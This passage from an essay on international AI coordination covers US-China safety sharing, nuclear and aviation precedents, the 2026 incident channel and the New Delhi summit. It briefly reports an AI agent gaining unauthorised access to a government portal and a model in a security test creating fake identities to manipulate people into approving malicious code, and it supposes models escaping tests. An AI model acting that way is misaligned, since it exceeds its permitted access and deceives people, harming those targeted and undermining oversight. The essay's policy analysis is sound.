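How much a country fears falling behind depends on where in the table it thinks it is. Suppose only A adopts a single 90-day wait, which delays all its later capabilities by 90 days. If the value A has in use grows 10 percent a year, the wait reduces it by about 2 percent. If that value triples every year, the reduction is about 24 percent, enough to put A behind B despite its 13 percent lead. Repeated waits would add to the loss, although B would slow down too if it relied on A's research.

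A government that believes Ding can therefore accept a short delay without asking anything of its rivals. It would worry more about a rival that trained its engineers better. A government that believes Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would be reluctant to wait alone, and might see a rival's training run as a reason for sabotage. Its officials have the strongest reason to want slower frontier development, because they expect AI to become powerful before anyone can control it, but they also have the most to lose by slowing down first. They therefore need an agreement they can verify.

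## Nuclear safety sharing, the US–China talks and the New Delhi summit

Only a few companies, nearly all American or Chinese, build frontier models, so an agreement to slow them down could begin with two governments. If either government broke a limit on training, the other would probably drop it too. Safe use of AI in clinics, banks and schools depends on almost every government, but they don't all have to act at once. If ten of twenty countries make hospitals report AI failures, patients in those ten are safer whatever the others do.

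Governments have so far agreed on much less than a limit on AI training. In 2026 they discussed warning each other of accidents, keeping people involved in military decisions and spreading AI to poorer countries. The histories of nuclear weapons and civil aviation provide a longer record of what rivals will share when each fears the other's accidents.

### When nuclear rivals helped each other

In the early 1960s American engineers began fitting nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that stop anyone from arming a weapon without the right code. The United States would benefit if Soviet weapons had similar locks, because a rogue Soviet officer could start a war as easily as an American one. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the idea in a public speech, partly so that Soviet officials would hear of it.

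Ding studied such transfers in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). A country can share a simple idea in a speech, but more complex methods involve know-how that engineers cannot easily write down, so scientists from both countries have to work together. If the helping country explains too much, it may reveal how its own weapons work. Ding therefore thinks the outcome depends on trust between the scientists as well as on relations between their governments.

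American help to Russia was a success. In 1992, soon after the Soviet collapse, the heads of American and Russian weapons laboratories visited each other's sites. Their scientists then installed alarms, cameras and accounting systems to detect missing plutonium or enriched uranium. They also exchanged information for about a decade on keeping warheads safe and secure, under an agreement signed in December 1994.

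A similar programme with China failed. American and Chinese weapons scientists began exchanges in 1994, and in 1998 they demonstrated equipment for guarding and counting nuclear material at an institute in Beijing. In 1999 a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs, and the exchanges ended before the equipment had spread much further.

The two cases differed in more than trust. Russia needed money, and Washington feared that thieves would take Russian uranium. Russia also had little to learn about weapons from the Americans, whereas China had fewer and older designs, so its scientists could have learned more from a careless conversation.

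On that last point, AI today looks more like the Russian case. Chinese laboratories trail American ones by months, so American laboratories would reveal less by discussing safety than they would have when the gap was years. The politics look more like those around China in 1999, because American officials already accuse Chinese laboratories of copying American models.

### Safety methods that also improve the product

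A lock makes a nuclear warhead safer without making it more powerful, but many AI safety methods also improve the system. For example, developers train models on people's ratings of their answers to reduce harmful replies, and the same training made chatbots much better at following instructions. A model that ignores malicious instructions hidden in an email is safer, and a company can also trust it with more work.

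*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) examines this problem across different areas of safety research. Joint research could advance a rival's capabilities, expose sensitive information or give the rival an opportunity to do harm. The paper finds that methods for verifying agreements and shared safety protocols may be suitable areas for cooperation. Both can be useful to a rival without revealing much about how to build a better model.

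The doubt about sharing is stronger if national advantage comes from adoption. A testing method that leads hospitals to trust AI raises a country's productivity, so a government that accepts Ding's theory of growth might guard the method as closely as others guard model weights. It would have less reason to guard a method that only prevents laboratory accidents.

But withholding such methods also has drawbacks. Airbnb runs Alibaba's Qwen models in its customer service, so a safer Qwen protects American travellers as well as Chinese ones. Researchers also publish much of their safety work. AISI, the British testing institute, gives away its software for evaluating models, so Chinese laboratories can download it. Secrecy is therefore likely to matter most for unpublished details, such as how a company detects misuse or secures its weights.

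### China's safety record in aviation and nuclear power

Ding found that China often leads the world on safety measures in civil aviation and nuclear power. When the US Federal Aviation Administration was helping India improve its aviation safety, it pointed to China as a model. Yet many people expect the worst AI accident to happen in China, Ding told Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation that supports his work on this question. They worry that technology there may develop faster than regulation, and that there is no free press or opposition party to expose what officials hide. Precedents include Chernobyl in the Soviet Union and the Bhopal gas disaster in India.

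Chinese aviation became safe while growing very quickly. Airlines carried about 270 million passengers in 2010 and 660 million in 2019. Between August 2010 and March 2022, no Chinese passenger airline had a fatal crash. With several million flights a year, a rate of one fatal crash per million flights would have meant a few crashes every year, so the record is strong evidence of real improvement.

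The nuclear record is much weaker evidence. China went from 13 working reactors in 2010 to more than 55 in 2024 without a severe accident, but its reactors have run for only about 700 years combined. Even if they averaged one severe accident per 1,000 years of operation, they would have had about an even chance of a clean record. That record is therefore too short to refute the claim in New Paradigms Forum's *Competitive Strategy vis-a-vis China* that Chinese officials put nuclear expansion ahead of safety and that regulators could not keep up.

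According to Ding, American aviation protects pilots and technicians who report mistakes, while in China fear of punishment kept people quiet. Ding's early interviews suggest that the Chinese authorities solved this by increasing the penalties for failing to report. A penalty for hiding failures might also work on Chinese mayors who have to meet AI adoption targets.

International industry associations also did much to improve safety, mostly in private. One airline's crash damages the reputation of all airlines, so the safest companies have a reason to help the weakest. Nuclear operators formed a similar association after Chernobyl. The operators of a badly run plant are more willing to compare its figures with their competitors' if the public will never see them, and Ding thinks private shaming may work better than public shaming in these industries. But because the figures are private,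 the public cannot judge whether it does.

AI companies may feel this pressure less. If a hospital's AI system harms a patient, other hospitals may stop buying AI, but they may instead switch to a competitor's system. The association would probably work better among hospitals, which all use similar systems and do not want to repeat each other's mistakes.

Ding also noted that nobody had a concrete picture of an AI accident comparable to a plane crash, which made prevention harder to organise. Smaller incidents have since occurred. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that in June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. During a security test, an Anthropic model created fake identities and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code. Neither incident killed anyone, but one government might want to explain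 events like these to another.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in September

At the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the US and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in or by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on communication in military crises, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The article quotes analysts who valued the new working groups although the summit produced no major breakthrough.

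The US and Chinese accounts differ mainly in the name. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both sides had agreed to use Trump's preferred term instead of "artificial intelligence". China's State Council used "AI" throughout its statement, as did Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The difference matters little as long as both sides mean the same technology. It could cause trouble later, because many researchers use "superintelligence" only for systems far more capable than people, and an agreement about those systems would leave out the models that hospitals and hackers use today.

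Neither government said what counts as an incident. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the United States had earlier proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Such a system could cover an attack on a power grid but not a model that escaped from a test without doing damage. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that it is unclear what each side would tell the other.

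A nuclear treaty offers a model for such a definition. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, but the Soviet Union did not disclose this until two days later, after a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. Within five months, governments had negotiated a convention on early notification. It covers accidents that release, or are likely to release, radioactive material that could cross a border and affect safety in another country. The country responsible must tell the countries that may be affected what happened, where and when. An AI version could cover any system that acts outside its developer's control and reaches computers in another country.

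Sweden detected radiation from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union disclosed the accident, but investigators often cannot tell who launched a cyberattack, or whether a person or an escaped model did it. The channel could therefore be most useful when a government wants to say that an attack was an accident. If an American model escaped from a test and damaged a Chinese electricity company, a quick warning with technical details could help the company stop the model, and would give Beijing a reason to believe that Washington had not ordered the attack.

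A government can only pass on what its companies tell it, though, so the channel depends on domestic rules for reporting incidents. Confidentiality may help, for the reason Ding gives about nuclear plants. A company would probably admit more in a confidential report than in one its customers could read.

A crisis channel also depends on the other side answering. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and Beijing declined. Regular test messages would show whether the AI channel works, but not whether anyone will answer in a crisis. On 10 or 11 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still saying that the two countries were setting up the channel, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

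The governments also want different things from the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. A month later China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the two countries should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). An incident channel fits both positions because it requires neither side to accept a rule. The governments would have to settle their disagreement to agree on any limit on what companies may build.

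### What the leaders said after Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington announced tighter controls on China's access to AI chips. Trump told NBC that both men had a strong interest in the subject and thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He said they had not discussed a definition. He also said that day that he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it. Without an agreed text, nobody can check whether a country has the guardrails.

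The next day Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, gives only Bessent's version. By contrast, when President Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments included the point in their published accounts.

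Bessent's version covers far more than nuclear weapons but is less precise. He spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major" ones. The first wording might rule out a missile defence system that has seconds to react, while the second could allow an army to let AI choose hundreds of small targets. A commander who approves a long list of targets in ten seconds has still taken part in the decision, and an army that adopts AI faster than it retrains its officers could easily come to work this way.

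Outsiders cannot watch a rival's command posts, so they would have to rely on indirect signs, such as published doctrine or the way an army trains. A promise may still help even if nobody can verify it, because officers who want to resist handing decisions to a machine can point to it. The promise addresses the danger that a software error starts or widens a war, but not criminal attacks on banks.

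Bessent said competition between the countries would not affect the agreement. That is plausible for the economy, since requiring a human to approve military strikes does not make factories less productive. It is less certain in a war, when the side that waits for human approval may be slower. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### The New Delhi summit

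In February 2026, India hosted the fourth in a series of international AI summits. The first, held in Britain in 2023, concentrated on dangers from frontier models. The New Delhi summit focused mainly on access to AI and what countries could do with it, which suited the many governments whose countries have AI users but no frontier developer.

More than 80 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed the summit's declaration. The declaration refers to a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a voluntary text on widening access to the basic resources for building AI and on supporting local innovation. As in the Biden administration's chip rule, "diffusion" here means spread between countries, not through an economy.

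The declaration also mentions a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, tests and good practice that any country can adapt. This could save small regulators a lot of work. For example, a health ministry in Rwanda could take another country's test for an AI system that reads medical scans and check only whether the test suits its own clinics and patients.

Several leading developers made separate voluntary commitments at the summit to share anonymous statistics on how people use AI and to improve tests of their models in more languages and settings. These would fill gaps in adoption data and in safety testing outside English. Outsiders can check whether a company publishes its statistics and test results, but they would need access to the model to know whether the test results are right.

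None of these texts sets deadlines, imposes penalties or provides for inspections, which is probably why so many governments could endorse them, including an American administration that rejects global governance of AI. The texts are most useful against careless use and failures in places that developers have neglected. They offer little protection from deliberate attacks, because attackers also benefit from wider access.

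### China's proposed organisation and its training offers

In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely home. China presented it as a place to coordinate development, rules and technical standards, with special attention to poorer countries. China had already promised to hold ten AI workshops for developing countries by the end of 2025. According to Chinese state media and commentators cited by Asia Times (2026), China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly from the Global South, at the Shanghai AI conference in July 2026. They believed these partnerships had made the United States more eager to hold an AI summit.

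Training people to run AI systems could do more for adoption than access alone. Similarly, Chinese plants in the 1950s gained more lasting benefits from Soviet machines when know-how came with them. Such training may also help a country notice when AI systems go wrong.

But a supplier has little reason to teach its customers how to find faults in its products. This applies both to America's programme for exporting packages of chips and models and to Chinese workshops. A regulator would learn more from testing American and Chinese models side by side. Workshops are easy to count, but a better measure of their success would be whether attendees can later run a safety test without help.

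A Chinese-led organisation could also divide adopting countries into blocs. If its members reported AI failures in one format and America's partners used another, it would be harder to spot faults common to both groups.

### Few parties or many

The forms of coordination differ most in how many countries they need and in what outsiders can check.

| Form of coordination | Who has to take part | What others can check | Main harm it addresses |
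|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing safety methods | Laboratories in two rival countries | Whether the method works, because the recipient can test it | Accidents |
| Incident channel | Two governments and the companies that report to them | Whether messages get an answer | Accidents that look like attacks |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Armed forces that use advanced AI | Very little | War through machine error |
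| New Delhi texts | Most countries, plus developers | Published tests and statistics | Careless use and neglected languages |
| Training for regulators | Donors and recipients | Whether trainees can run a test | Weak oversight |
| Limit on frontier training | Countries with frontier developers or very large data centres | Large clusters of chips | Loss of control and dangerous new abilities |

The last form does not exist yet. Proposals to pace frontier development would need it, and checks on chips and data centres could help verify it. Most of the other forms are easier to start, and several would be worth having even without a frontier agreement.

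Cooperation between adopting countries becomes more valuable as more of them join, because together they can find rare faults. Suppose 3,000 patients in each of twenty countries use the same AI system, and it seriously harms one patient in 10,000. A single country has a 26 percent chance of seeing at least one case, while the twenty countries together would expect six among their 60,000 patients. To recognise these cases as one problem, the countries would need a common reporting form and someone to read the reports, which would cost far less than a frontier inspection system.

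Many of these countries have little influence over the technology. Vashistha (2026) complains in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* that while Washington and Beijing compete, the rest of the world has little say in how AI is built, tested and governed. The September agreement is an example. South Korea has no place in a two-country channel, although attackers reportedly used a DeepSeek model against its banks.

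A small group can still agree more easily, and inviting 190 countries to negotiate a limit on frontier training could delay it for years. The nuclear convention suggests a compromise in which a few states run the dangerous equipment and negotiate over it, while every country that an accident might affect has a right to a warning. The United States and China could promise to warn other countries about AI incidents without giving them a vote on what US and Chinese laboratories build.

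Adopting countries also have some power as customers. A group of health ministries could refuse to buy an AI system until its developer published safety tests in their languages. This would work best with companies that sell access to their models. It would work less well with the Chinese open-weight models that many African developers prefer, because a company that charges nothing for its model doesn't lose a sale when a ministry refuses it. The ministries could instead set the same condition for the local firms that sell them finished products built on these models, since those firms need the contracts.
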